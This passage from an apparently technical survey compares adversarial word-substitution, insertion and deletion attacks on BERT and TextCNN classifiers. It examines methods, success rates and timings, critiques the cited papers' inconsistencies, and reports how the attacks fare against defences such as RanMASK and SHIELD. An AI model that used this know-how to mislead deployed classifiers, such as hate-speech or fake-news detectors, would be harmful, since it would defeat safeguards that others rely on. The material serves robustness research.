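The language model supplies words that fit the sentence, and the neighbours are meant to preserve its meaning. For an insertion, the attack puts a mask to the left of the chosen word. It then uses only the first two distributions, with equal weight, because there is no old word to find neighbours for. Unlike the 2019 attack, this one does not use the victim model to choose the word.

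A removal needs no new word, so the attack would otherwise propose the same shortened text repeatedly. Ni and colleagues therefore let it carry out a removal only with probability 1/k and otherwise leave the text unchanged. If k were 10, an iteration would propose an actual removal 2% of the time and an insertion 20% of the time. This rule also reduces the imbalance described earlier, where a removal was ten times as likely as the insertion it would undo. The two moves now have roughly equal chances if the inserted word is a typical one from the model's top k, apart from differences in how likely each position is.

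### How it accepts an edit and picks a result

The target distribution adds a score for misleading the victim to a score for staying close to the original text x:

π(x′) = (R + λ · Sem(x′, x)) / C.

Sem is the cosine similarity between the two texts' sentence encodings, λ sets its weight, and C is a constant that cancels in the acceptance rule. If p_y is the victim's probability for the correct class and K is the number of classes, then

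R = 1 − p_y when p_y > 1/K, and R = 1 − 1/K otherwise.

The cap on R is meant to stop the chain from sacrificing meaning for a more confident mistake. With two classes, R reaches 0.5 when the label flips and stays there, so from then on only greater similarity can raise the weight. With more than two classes, the label can flip before R reaches the cap, which contradicts Ni and colleagues' statement that all successful texts have the same R. In one of their own examples, a six-class task, a rival attack succeeded with a text for which the victim still gave the correct class a probability of 21.1%, but the cap applies only at 16.7% or below.

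Unlike the 2019 target, this one does not reward fluency. The attack relies on the masked language model to propose words that read well.

The acceptance probability is the standard one, and it has an awkward effect here. Suppose that λ is 1 and the chain proposes replacing "never" with "hardly". This lowers the correct logit by 2 and the probability of the positive label from 0.95 to 0.72, and the similarity is 0.95. The weight rises from 1.05 to 1.23, a factor of 1.17. But "hardly" matters less to the victim than "never" did, with a drop of 1.0 instead of 3.0. If the other words' drops stay the same, the walk would choose this position 75% of the time when making the edit but only 29% of the time when undoing it. If the two words are equally likely as replacements for each other, the acceptance probability is

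1.17 × 0.29/0.75 ≈ 0.45.

The chain would therefore reject this helpful edit more often than not, and would always accept its reversal. The position rule directs the search towards the words most important to the victim model, but the acceptance rule partly offsets that advantage.

The correction also requires more queries, because the attack needs a deletion score for every word of the new text to work out how likely the reverse move is. For a 38-word news item, that is about 39 queries per new text, compared with about 30 per proposal in the 2019 attack. Ni and colleagues do not report query counts or their values for k, λ or the number of iterations.

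The attack runs for a fixed number of iterations, even if the label flips early. It then returns the misclassified text with the fewest modifications among those the chain visited.

### Success rates against rival attacks

The experiments cover four datasets. AG's News has news items on four topics, with an average of 38 words per item. Emotion has short statements in six emotional categories, SST2 has sentences labelled positive or negative, and texts in both average 19 words. Ni adds the fourth, IMDB film reviews, in the thesis.

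Each dataset has two victim models, a BERT-type classifier and a smaller network called TextCNN. TextCNN is described as an embedding layer followed by an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, although the name suggests a convolutional one. The victims' accuracy before the attacks ranged from 83% to 97%. An edited text counted as a success only if its similarity was above 0.5 and its modification rate was below 25%.

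Ni and colleagues used TextAttack to run seven rival attacks. The strongest were PWWS, a greedy attack that swaps words for synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus; CLARE, which can also insert and merge words; and a particle swarm attack, which only swaps words. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Dataset and victim | PWWS | CLARE | Particle swarm | Fraud's Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, BERT | 76.8 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 81.9 |
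| AG's News, TextCNN | 85.3 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Emotion, BERT | 91.8 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| Emotion, TextCNN | 98.2 | 97.1 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SST2, BERT | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 99.3 |
| SST2, TextCNN | 98.1 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 100 |

Fraud's Bargain Attack has the highest success rate in every row, but its lead is clear only on AG's News, where it beats PWWS by 5 and 8 points. On the other two datasets, the best rival already succeeds on more than 96% of texts, and the lead is below 3 points, shrinking to less than a tenth of a point on Emotion with BERT. Ni and colleagues do not say how many texts they attacked, so readers cannot tell whether such small gaps are due to chance. A wider set of edits does not guarantee a higher success rate, since CLARE does worse than PWWS in four of the six rows.

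The other attacks had much lower success rates on AG's News with BERT, from 47.7% for BERT-Attack to 15.3% for A2T, which swaps synonyms in an order set by gradients. TextAttack's ready-made attacks have their own constraints, so some of these low rates may be due to stricter limits rather than a weaker search.

Fraud's Bargain Attack also made fewer edits. On AG's News with BERT, its modification rate was 11.0%, or about four words per text, compared with 17.9% for PWWS (about seven words) and 14.2% for CLARE. Its average perplexity was 133, compared with 321 for PWWS and 233 for CLARE. It makes fewer edits partly because it chooses the least edited of all the successful examples it finds, while a greedy attack such as PWWS stops at its first success.

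Individual sentences can still be strange when the average is low. In a news item about a police card-fraud unit, the attack inserted "emancipation" before "171 arrests", which cut TextCNN's score for the correct topic to 1.9%. A reader would still recognise the topic but would notice the word. A less conspicuous edit, in an Emotion example, changed "feeling" to "sensing" and cut BERT's score for the correct emotion to 0.6%.

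Some of the printed examples raise doubts about how the attack results were recorded. Ni and colleagues list two rival attacks on an SST2 sentence as failures, although the victim model's scores for the correct class were 32.1% and 10.5%. With two classes, a score below 50% means that the model chose the wrong label. The attacks might have counted as failures because their texts broke the similarity limit, but each text has only a couple of changed words, and the paper doesn't give this explanation.

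The search is slow. Ni reports the following times against BERT, in seconds per text.

| Dataset | PWWS | Particle swarm | CLARE | Fraud's Bargain | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.7 | 73.8 | 130.5 | 120.2 | 707.9 |
| IMDB | 3.7 | 166.9 | 170.5 | 159.2 | 1,007.9 |

If these timings are right, attacking a thousand Emotion texts takes about 12 minutes with PWWS and about 33 hours with Fraud's Bargain Attack. The success rates therefore come from searches with very different computing times, and nobody gave PWWS the extra time to try other substitutions.

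### Targeted attacks, transfer and retraining

A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the victim model predicts one particular wrong label. For this setting, Ni and colleagues replace 1 − p_y in the target distribution with the victim's probability for the desired label. On Emotion, Fraud's Bargain Attack then succeeded on 57.2% of texts against BERT and 65.1% against TextCNN, compared with 21.2% and 32.6% for PWWS. These leads of more than 30 points are far larger than any in the untargeted tests. Emotion has six labels, so causing a particular mistake is harder than causing any mistake, which leaves more room for a better search to improve the success rate. However, Ni and colleagues do not explain how they adapted PWWS, which usually ranks words using only the correct label.

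They also tested *transfer*, whether a text that misleads one classifier also misleads another. They ran the Emotion examples made against BERT on TextCNN, and those made against TextCNN on BERT. Examples from Fraud's Bargain Attack lowered the second classifier's accuracy more than examples from any rival attack, though the paper shows this only in a chart.

For retraining, Ni and colleagues added between 1,000 and 6,000 adversarial examples to TextCNN's SST2 training data. Examples from Fraud's Bargain Attack gave the best accuracy on ordinary test sentences, and the classifier retrained on them best resisted a faster version of the genetic word-swap attack. This is more encouraging than the 2019 retraining results, but the genetic attack only swaps words, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining protects a classifier from insertions and removals, or from Fraud's Bargain Attack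 itself.

### What insertion and removal add

The thesis contains the most useful experiment for comparing the edits. Ni ran the attack on AG's News with TextCNN as the victim and varied the probability of each edit, keeping insertion and removal equally likely. The last row of the table shows the greedy word-swap attack from the main experiment.

| Substitute / insert / remove | Success (%) | Modification rate (%) | Perplexity |
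|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 69.1 | 16.3 | 231 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 201 |
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 94.1 | 15.1 | 179 |
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 (default) | 93.1 | 10.3 | 133 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 91.1 | 12.3 | 112 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 87.0 | 14.3 | 110 |
| PWWS | 85.3 | 16.5 | 277 |

The attack succeeds on 87.0% of texts with substitution alone and on 93.1% with the default mix of insertion, removal and substitution, which cuts the number of failures almost in half. The mix also lowers the modification rate from 14.3% to 10.3%. This fits the idea that inserting or removing one word can sometimes replace several substitutions.

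The gain in success comes with a rise in perplexity from 110 to 133, or about a fifth. With insertion and removal at 0.1 each, the attack keeps two thirds of that gain, and perplexity rises by only two points. Ni recommends the default because it combines a high success rate with few modifications and high similarity.

Without any substitution, success falls to 69.1%. Ni attributes the low rates at the top of the table to the constraints, because insertions and removals can mislead the victim but often produce texts that break the limits on similarity or modification. Another likely reason is that the attack carries out only one in k of the removals it selects, so many iterations leave the text unchanged. If k is 10, this happens in 45% of iterations without substitution, 18% with the default mix and none with substitution alone. The run without substitution therefore has fewer chances to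 succeed. This also makes the gain from the default mix more impressive, since that run did better than the run with substitution alone despite proposing fewer edits.

The experiment can't separate the effects of insertion and removal, because their probabilities always change together. Insertion may account for most of the gain because the attack proposes it k times as often. But a removal often deletes one of the words most important to the victim model, so a few removals could make a large difference.

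The same table explains part of the lead over PWWS. Fraud's Bargain Attack leads by 7.8 points with the default mix of edits and by 1.7 points with substitution alone, so insertion and removal account for 78% of the lead. That comparison is fair because only the mix of edits changes. The remaining 22% can't be credited to the random search alone, because the two attacks also choose from different words. PWWS is limited to WordNet synonyms, while Fraud's Bargain Attack can use any word that a masked language model predicts, whether or not it means the same as the original.

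A further experiment by Ni, again on AG's News with TextCNN, shows how much the choice of words matters.

| Source of candidate words | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.9 |
| Masked language model | 81.1 |
| Language model and neighbours (default) | 93.1 |

Changing the source of words changes the success rate by 38 points, six times the effect of adding insertion and removal. With WordNet alone, Fraud's Bargain Attack falls 30 points behind PWWS, which uses the same thesaurus. This suggests that its random search may be worse than PWWS's greedy search and that better candidate words make up for it. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a thesaurus lists replacements for a word but no obvious candidates for an insertion, and Ni doesn't say what the attack inserted in that run.

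### The run without an acceptance rule

Ni and colleagues credit their results partly to the random search, which they say can escape local optima. Their evidence for the Metropolis-Hastings rule is a run on AG's News in which the word manipulation process proposes edits as before but the chain accepts them all.

| Victim | Acceptance rule | Success (%) | Modification rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
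| BERT | None | 21.4 | 17.2 | 331 |
| BERT | Metropolis-Hastings | 81.9 | 11.0 | 133 |
| TextCNN | None | 25.2 | 19.2 | 281 |
| TextCNN | Metropolis-Hastings | 93.1 | 10.3 | 133 |

The Fraud's Bargain Attack paper concludes that the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is effective at selecting adversarial texts. The gap is very large, but the comparison is with a walk that has no selection step, so any preference for edits that mislead the victim model or preserve the meaning comes only from the proposals. In a 38-word news item, ten edits to different words exceed the 25% limit. The unfiltered walk makes an edit in at least four iterations out of five, so it can exceed the limit in about a dozen iterations. After that, it can succeed only if later edits undo earlier ones.

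Almost any sensible filter would beat this baseline. A hill-climbing version could use the same random proposals and target but accept only edits that raise the target's value, which would also discard edits that damage the text for no benefit. If Metropolis-Hastings beat hill climbing with the same number of queries, that would be evidence that accepting worse texts helps. Ni and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the 60-point gap shows that filtering edits helps, but not that a Markov chain filters them better than hill climbing would.

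## Samplers that undo their own changes

A random search tends to accumulate unnecessary edits. A chain may accept one word swap because it helps a little and later find another that flips the label by itself. The first swap then stays in the text until the chain proposes and accepts its removal. Fraud's Bargain Attack deals with this only at the end, when it returns the least edited of its successful texts.

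Two other attacks undo edits during the search. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), who also developed Fraud's Bargain Attack, built the Reversible Jump Attack. It only substitutes words, so it shows what a Markov chain can do without insertion and deletion. In *R&R*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) describe Rewrite and Rollback, which rewrites several words at once and can change the length of the text.

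### Sampling the number of changed words

Peter Green published reversible jump sampling in 1995 for problems in which the number of unknowns is unknown. For example, a statistician who doesn't know how many variables belong in a model can let a Markov chain add and drop them. Ni and colleagues treat the number of changed words, m, in the same way. A "jump" in their sampler changes m but not the total number of words in the text.

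At each step the chain proposes raising or lowering m by one. The odds depend on word importance, which is again the drop in the victim's logit for the correct class when a word is deleted. If L₁ is the sum of these drops over the words changed so far and L₂ the sum over the rest, then

P(m − 1) = exp(L₁) / [exp(L₁) + exp(L₂)],

and P(m + 1) is the remainder. To raise m, the chain picks one of the unchanged words, all with equal chances, and replaces it. To lower m, it picks one of the changed words, again with equal chances, and restores the original. For each replacement it takes 30 candidates from a masked language model and 30 from HowNet, a thesaurus that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and draws evenly from the words on both lists.

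Importance therefore influences whether the chain adds or removes a change, but not which word it picks. Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sentence "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". The greedy attack PWWS changes "not", "movie" and "hate", the three words whose deletion lowers the victim's score most, and fails. The Reversible Jump Attack succeeds by changing only "because" to "as", although deleting "because" hardly affects the score. On AG's News, 31% of the words that the full attack changes are function words such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions, compared with 16% for PWWS.

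Ni and colleagues expect reversible jump sampling to outperform plain Metropolis-Hastings because the right number of changes, m, varies between texts. But the acceptance formula they give is the Metropolis-Hastings formula, with the proposal probability split into one factor for m and one for everything else. Words are discrete, so the standard formula already covers moves that change m, as it does insertion and deletion in the earlier attacks.

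### One restoration, worked through

The target distribution is

π(x′) ∝ (1 − F(x′)) · Sem(x, x′),

where F is the victim's probability for the correct label and Sem the similarity to the original text x. Fraud's Bargain Attack adds two similar terms, whereas this target multiplies them, which makes it much steeper. In the earlier example, replacing "never" with "hardly" raised the weight by a factor of 1.17. With the product, the weight rises from 0.05 × 1 to 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.266, a factor of 5.3.

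Suppose the chain has also changed "film" to "movie", so the current text is "The movie was hardly dull". The victim gives the correct label a probability of 0.70, the similarity is 0.90, and the weight is 0.27. The chain now proposes restoring "film", which would lower the weight only to 0.266, so the change to "movie" adds little to the attack.

With the same importance scores as before (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 3.0 and 1.0), the two changed words add up to 3.5 and the other three to 1.3. The chain proposes lowering m with probability 0.90 and picks "film" rather than "never" half the time, so it proposes this restoration with probability 0.45. The reverse move is much less likely. From "The film was hardly dull", the chain proposes raising m with probability 0.23, picks "film" from four unchanged words, and picks "movie" from, say, five candidates, which gives 0.012 in total. The acceptance probability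 is

α = (0.266 / 0.27) × (0.012 / 0.45) ≈ 0.03.

The chain would keep the unnecessary change about 97% of the time, which is correct behavior for a sampler with this target. A text has many more versions with two changed words than with one, so if all versions have similar weights, the chain should spend most of its time among those with more changes. An attacker who wants few changes therefore needs a stronger penalty or a separate step that removes unnecessary ones.

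The rule for m is also very sensitive to the size of the logits. In the "thrillers" example, the printed drops add up to about 50. After changing "because", the chain would propose restoring it with a probability of about 10⁻²². The acceptance rule multiplies by this probability, so a chain that followed the printed formulas would practically never accept the edit in the example. The program presumably scales the scores down or departs from the formula in another way.

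### Restoring and updating

The separate step is called *modification reduction*, and it follows each step of the Reversible Jump Attack. It has two parts. The restoring part goes through the changed words and decides independently whether to keep each change, with probability

exp(I) / (1 + exp(I)),

where I is the word's importance. It would keep the change to "never" 95% of the time and the change to "film" 62% of the time. The Metropolis-Hastings rule then accepts or rejects the resulting text as a whole.

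The restoring part can only remove changes, so the probability of the reverse move is zero and the rule should reject every restoration. Ni and colleagues don't explain how they avoid this. They probably treat a restored word as one that the same step could change back, with the "keep" probability given above. If so, restoring "film" gets a correction factor of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, and the attack always accepts it.

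The updating part draws new substitutes for all the words that are still changed, leaves m unchanged, and applies the acceptance rule again. The next jump starts from the result. At the end, the attack returns one of its successful texts. According to the pseudo-code, this is the text with the fewest changes, but according to the accompanying explanation, it is the one most similar to the original.

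Ni and colleagues also applied modification reduction to the output of five other attacks on AG's News, including PWWS and a particle swarm attack, and it lowered the modification rate of all five. They show this only in a chart and don't give the success rates of the combined attacks.

### Results against eight rivals

The datasets and victim models are the same as in Fraud's Bargain Attack. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for the chain with and without modification reduction and for four of the eight baseline attacks. TextFooler is a greedy attack from 2020 that replaces important words with near-synonyms, and "M-H 2019" is the Metropolis-Hastings attack of Zhang and colleagues.

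| Dataset and victim | M-H 2019 | PWWS | TextFooler | Particle swarm | Jump only | Jump + reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, BERT | 41.2 | 76.8 | 89.3 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| AG's News, TextCNN | 70.0 | 85.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 88.3 | 93.8 |
| Emotion, BERT | 77.1 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Emotion, TextCNN | 95.1 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 99.3 |
| SST2, BERT | 84.5 | 93.9 | 90.4 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
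| SST2, TextCNN | 85.5 | 98.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| IMDB, BERT | 79.9 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| IMDB, TextCNN | 91 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 100.0 |

The full attack has the highest success rate in every row. Without modification reduction, the chain beats all its rivals in only three rows and does worse than PWWS in four. Modification reduction is designed to remove edits, but it also raises the success rate by up to 8 points, perhaps partly because the updating part tries new combinations of substitutes. The full attack also tests up to three new texts per iteration instead of one, but this may matter less because Ni and colleagues allowed 1,000 iterations, and the results on SST2 with BERT levelled off after about 100.

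On AG's News with BERT, the full attack changed 10.3% of the words, or about four per text, compared with 21.6% for both TextFooler and the particle swarm attack. The jump alone, without modification reduction, changed 11.1%, so it accounts for most of this advantage. The full attack's texts also scored higher on similarity than the other attacks' texts in most cases, but this comparison favours it because the same sentence encoder computes both Sem in its target distribution and the similarity scores in the evaluation.

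On AG's News with TextCNN, the full attack succeeded on 85.1% of texts with candidate words from HowNet alone, 90.1% with those from the language model alone and 93.8% with only the words on both lists. This is surprising because the shared list is the shortest of the three, and an attack with either longer list could produce every text that the shared list allows. The shared list probably did better because the chain wasted fewer proposals on poor substitutes.

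### The 2019 attack as a baseline

In the rerun, the 2019 attack succeeded on only 41.2% of AG's News texts against BERT, compared with 89.3% for TextFooler. On IMDB it succeeded on 91% of texts against TextCNN, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 98.7% against their own victim model.

These figures are weak evidence against the original attack. The baseline's use of gradients suggests the white-box version, which only replaces words, so the rerun may not have inserted or deleted anything. Ni and colleagues also say they ran their baselines with TextAttack, which lists no Markov-chain attack on classifiers, so they must have added this one themselves. A poor adaptation could have lowered its success rate. The 48-point gap to TextFooler shows that a Markov chain does not guarantee a good attack, but it can't be used to compare the two search methods.

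### Substitution alone against all three edits

Comparing the full Reversible Jump Attack with Fraud's Bargain Attack is more informative, because the same team tested both on the same datasets and victim models. Their success rates differ by no more than 2 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and victim, and their modification rates do so in all eight. An attack that only substitutes words can therefore roughly match one that also inserts and removes them.

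The exception is AG's News with BERT, where the Reversible Jump Attack leads by 96.7% to 81.9%. This lead is hard to trust because the two papers report different success rates for the particle swarm attack on the same dataset and victim, 67.8% in one and 93.4% in the other, although its modification rate is 21.6% in both. Limits on similarity and modification don't obviously explain the difference, because the success rate for PWWS is 76.8% in both papers, even though the Fraud's Bargain experiments rejected texts that broke such limits and the Reversible Jump paper lists none.

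In targeted attacks on Emotion, however, Fraud's Bargain Attack did better than the Reversible Jump Attack. It succeeded on 57.2% of texts against BERT and 65.1% against TextCNN, compared with 28.0% and 57.1%. PWWS has the same success rates in both papers, so the conditions were probably the same. Insertion and removal may help more when the goal is harder. But Fraud's Bargain Attack can also choose from many more substitutes, including words that HowNet would not list as synonyms, which could explain its lead just as well.

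### The same timings under different names

Ni and colleagues report that the full Reversible Jump Attack takes 56.2 seconds per text against BERT on Emotion, and that it is faster than several rivals, including the 2019 attack at 414.0 seconds. Some of these timings also appear in the Fraud's Bargain paper, where Ni and colleagues used the same hardware, dataset and type of victim. Four rivals have identical times in both papers, which suggests that the team reused its measurements. But two of the times have different labels:

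| Seconds per text | Reversible Jump paper | Fraud's Bargain paper |
|---|---|---|
| 162.4 | Faster genetic attack | A2T |
| 414.0 | Metropolis-Hastings attack of 2019 | Faster genetic attack |

At least one paper must have mislabeled its results, since the faster genetic attack can't have taken both 162.4 and 414.0 seconds in the same measurement. Similarly, six of the eight success rates that the Fraud's Bargain paper gives for A2T appear in the Reversible Jump paper, but as those of the original genetic attack.

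The Reversible Jump Attack takes less time than the faster genetic attack, whichever time is correct, and much more than PWWS, which takes 0.7 seconds in both papers. But the 414.0 seconds may not be the 2019 attack's time, so the claim that the newer chain is seven times as fast has no reliable basis.

Two other timings look odd. The full attack is faster against BERT than the jump alone, which takes 66.9 seconds, even though modification reduction adds work to every iteration. TextFooler takes 40.5 seconds, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds for it on film-review sentences that are longer on average. They used a different graphics card, but that is unlikely to explain a ninetyfold difference.

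### Defences and retraining

Ni and colleagues also attacked BERT classifiers protected by one of two defences. Frequency-guided word substitution detects adversarial texts by replacing rare words with common ones and checking how the prediction changes. RanMASK trains the classifier on texts with randomly masked words. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Dataset and defence | M-H 2019 | PWWS | Particle swarm | Jump + reduction |
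|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word substitution | 34.9 | 66.1 | 80.0 | 88.1 |
| IMDB, RanMASK | 40.1 | 55.3 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| SST2, word substitution | 61.0 | 63.7 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| SST2, RanMASK | 39.6 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 86.7 |

The defences lowered the success rate of the Reversible Jump Attack by 12 to 17 points and that of PWWS by 23 to 44 points. The Reversible Jump Attack changes few words and can pick only substitutes that a language model rates as likely in that position, which may make its texts harder to detect. It leads the particle swarm attack by about 2 points in two of the four rows.

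Retraining helped less. Ni and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data in proportions of up to 40%, then attacked the retrained classifiers with the Reversible Jump Attack. Its success rate fell by a little over 10 points for BERT and about 5 for TextCNN, which hardly supports their conclusion that retraining "greatly improved" robustness. Accuracy on ordinary texts rose until adversarial examples made up roughly 30% of the training data, then declined.

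### Rewriting a phrase at a time

The 2021 version of Xu and colleagues' paper on Rewrite and Rollback introduced the random acceptance rule, and the version published in 2022 added the rollback. The attack needs the victim's class probabilities and some unlabelled text from the same domain to adapt its language model.

In each rewrite, the attack picks a few consecutive words, three by default, and replaces them with masks. The number of masks can equal the number of words or differ by one, so each rewrite can shorten or lengthen the text by one word. In one news item, "private lab" became "bio testing company", and BERT changed its topic label from technology to business. An attack that only swaps single words could not make this change, because the new phrase has three words instead of two.

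The attack fills each mask by sampling from the product of two distributions, neither of which uses the victim model. The first is the language model's prediction for that position, which favours fluent text. The second favours words that restore lost meaning. The attack adds up the word vectors of the original text and subtracts the sum for the masked text. The difference represents the missing meaning, and a word scores higher the more closely its vector points in that direction. With the default settings, a word whose vector points exactly that way gets about 150 times the weight of an unrelated word.

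A *critique score* C then measures the rewritten text. It starts at zero and falls if the text is less fluent than the original, if its similarity to the original is below 0.95, or if the victim still prefers the correct label. The attack accepts a rewrite from u to u′ with probability

α = min{1, exp[C(u′) − C(u)]}.

For example, if similarity drops from 0.95 to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the score falls by 1 and the attack accepts the rewrite with probability e⁻¹, or 37%. If the same rewrite also lowers the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.70 in a two-class task, the score rises by 1.7 overall and the attack always accepts.

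Xu and colleagues based this rule on Metropolis-Hastings. It can likewise accept worse texts, but it lacks the correction for asymmetric proposals. The walk therefore doesn't visit texts in proportion to exp(C) in the long run, as it would under Metropolis-Hastings, and it favors moves that are easy to propose but hard to reverse. This matters little to an attacker who needs only one good text.

After every ten rewrites, the attack rolls back edits in the texts that already fool the victim classifier. It finds the smallest set of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the current text back into the original. It then tries these edits from right to left and keeps each one that leaves the text misclassified. Unlike modification reduction, this step is deterministic. It can introduce grammatical errors, which later rewrites may repair. The attack works on 50 copies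 of the text in parallel and stops when half of them are misclassified or after 200 rewrites.

### Results with a strict similarity limit

Xu and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler and CLARE on five datasets. An adversarial text counted as a success only if its similarity to the original was above 0.95. The table gives the success rates against BERT in per cent.

| Task | TextFooler | CLARE | Rewrite and Rollback |
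|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG's News) | 16.8 | 28.8 | 54.1 |
| Film-review sentiment | 26.0 | 48.4 | 63.4 |
| Question types | 1.8 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| Hate speech | 30.6 | 31.0 | 55.3 |
| Fake news | 29.9 | 48.9 | 57.0 |

Rewrite and Rollback leads CLARE by an average of 16 points here, 13 against the larger RoBERTa model and 14 against FastText, a simpler classifier. The lead varies widely by task, and against FastText it is 36 points on question types but less than half a point on fake news.

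The similarity limit has a large effect. TextFooler succeeds on 16.8% of AG's News texts in this table, compared with 89.3% in the Reversible Jump experiments, where its texts had an average similarity of 0.77. The BERT classifiers also differed, but most of TextFooler's successes in those experiments would probably have failed the limit used here. The limit also favours Rewrite and Rollback, whose critique score penalises similarity below the same 0.95 threshold, measured by the same encoder. When Xu and colleagues varied the limit, their attack still led at most settings. It took 15.8 seconds per film review, about as long as CLARE and 35 times as long as TextFooler.

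Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. A filter that removes words with a large effect on perplexity cut the attack's success rate to 22.3% on AG's News and 23.1% on fake news, less than half the undefended rates. SHIELD, which modifies the victim model's last layer, cut it to 30.6% on AG's News but gave no protection on fake news, where the attack succeeded on 59.4% of texts. They conclude that existing defences cannot effectively stop the attack, which is fair for SHIELD on fake news but understates the filter's effect.

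### Which parts of the attack matter

Xu and colleagues replaced their attack's random acceptance rule with a greedy one that accepts a rewrite only if it raises the critique score, changing nothing else. This comparison is missing for Fraud's Bargain Attack. The random rule had the higher success rate on AG's News and fake news, which they attribute to the greedy version getting stuck in local optima. Because both versions propose rewrites in the same way, this is better evidence for accepting worse texts than any comparison between complete attacks. However, the results appear only as curves for two datasets, without repeated runs to show how much they vary by chance.

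The rollback had a large effect on the attack, which did worst without it, better with a single rollback at the end, and best with regular rollbacks during the search. Regular rollbacks let later rewrites improve the text that remains, which a single rollback at the end can't do.

Three-word spans worked best at most similarity limits, among rewritten spans of one to four words. If the attack masks a single word, the language model often predicts the original word again, leaving the text unchanged. Longer spans produce more variety but are more likely to change the meaning.

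Rewrite and Rollback includes no run that keeps the number of words fixed by turning off the options to use one mask fewer or one more. Its success therefore doesn't show whether changing the length of a text helps, since replacing three words with three others might work just as well.

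## Inserting and merging words without a Markov chain

BAE and CLARE, two attacks from 2020, insert words but choose their edits greedily instead of by random search. Both papers report results with substitution alone and with more kinds of edit, so comparing these results shows what the extra edits contribute without a Markov chain.

### Inserting a word beside an important one

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) first deletes each word in turn to rank the words by importance. To replace an important word, it masks the word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the gap. To insert a word, it keeps the important word and puts the mask to its left or right. It drops candidates that make the text too different from the original. For replacements, it also drops candidates that are a different part of speech from the old word.

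If any remaining candidate changes the label, the attack returns the resulting text that is most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word.

The attack has four versions: replacing words only, inserting words only, doing either at each word, and doing both at each word. The table shows a BERT classifier's percentage accuracy after each version of the attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

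| Task | No attack | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 96.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| Short film reviews | 85.3 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 90.7 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Subjective or objective | 97.0 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
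| Question types | 97.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

Insertion alone beat replacement alone on all seven tasks. Garg and Ramakrishnan also attacked two older kinds of classifier, for a total of 21 combinations of task and classifier. Insertion beat replacement in 15 of these, lost in five and tied in one. Allowing either edit beat replacement alone in all 21. The "both" version is usually the strongest, but some of its lead comes from editing more, since it can make two edits at every word.

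The constraints favoured insertion, however. Only replacements had to match a part of speech, and an insertion keeps every original word, which raises the encoder's similarity score. Against BERT, insert-only texts had average similarities of 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 for replace-only texts, so a threshold of 0.8 probably ruled out fewer insertions than replacements.

According to notes in TextAttack, based on correspondence with one of BAE's designers, the original program lowered the threshold to 0.1 for texts of fewer than 15 words, which lets almost anything through. The questions in the last row of the table have six to eight words. The program also compared each new text with the one before the latest edit, so a series of small changes could add up to a large one.

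Some insertions are harmless but odd, such as those that changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT classified as negative. Three annotators judged 100 texts from each of three datasets. They recognised the original sentiment in 84 to 85% of the replace-only texts, 79 to 84% of those with both edits and 90 to 96% of the unedited texts. The encoder, however, had given the texts with both edits higher similarity scores than the replace-only texts.

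Garg and Ramakrishnan also counted the texts that seemed to need each edit. On the short film reviews with BERT, the "either" version succeeded on 24.3% of texts where replacement alone had failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone had failed. They conclude that the first group needs insertion, but this is true only of their greedy search. A different search might succeed on some of those texts with replacements alone.

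Their figures also include a case where the extra choice made the attack less effective. On question types with an LSTM victim, accuracy fell to 18.0% with insertion alone but only to 20.4% when the attack could either insert or replace words. Their counts imply that insertion alone succeeded on 4% of the questions where the more flexible attack failed. On those questions, the flexible attack must have chosen a replacement that looked better at the time and could not undo it later.

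### Mask, fill and merge

CLARE, from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adds a third action, which turns two neighbouring words into one. It carries out all three actions by putting a mask in the text and using a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model related to BERT, to fill it. A *replace* action masks one word, an *insert* action adds a mask after a word, and a *merge* action replaces two adjacent words with a single mask. If the model fills a merged gap with one of the two old words, the other word is deleted.

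For each masked text x̃, the attack keeps the candidate words

Z = {z : p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃ with z) > ℓ},

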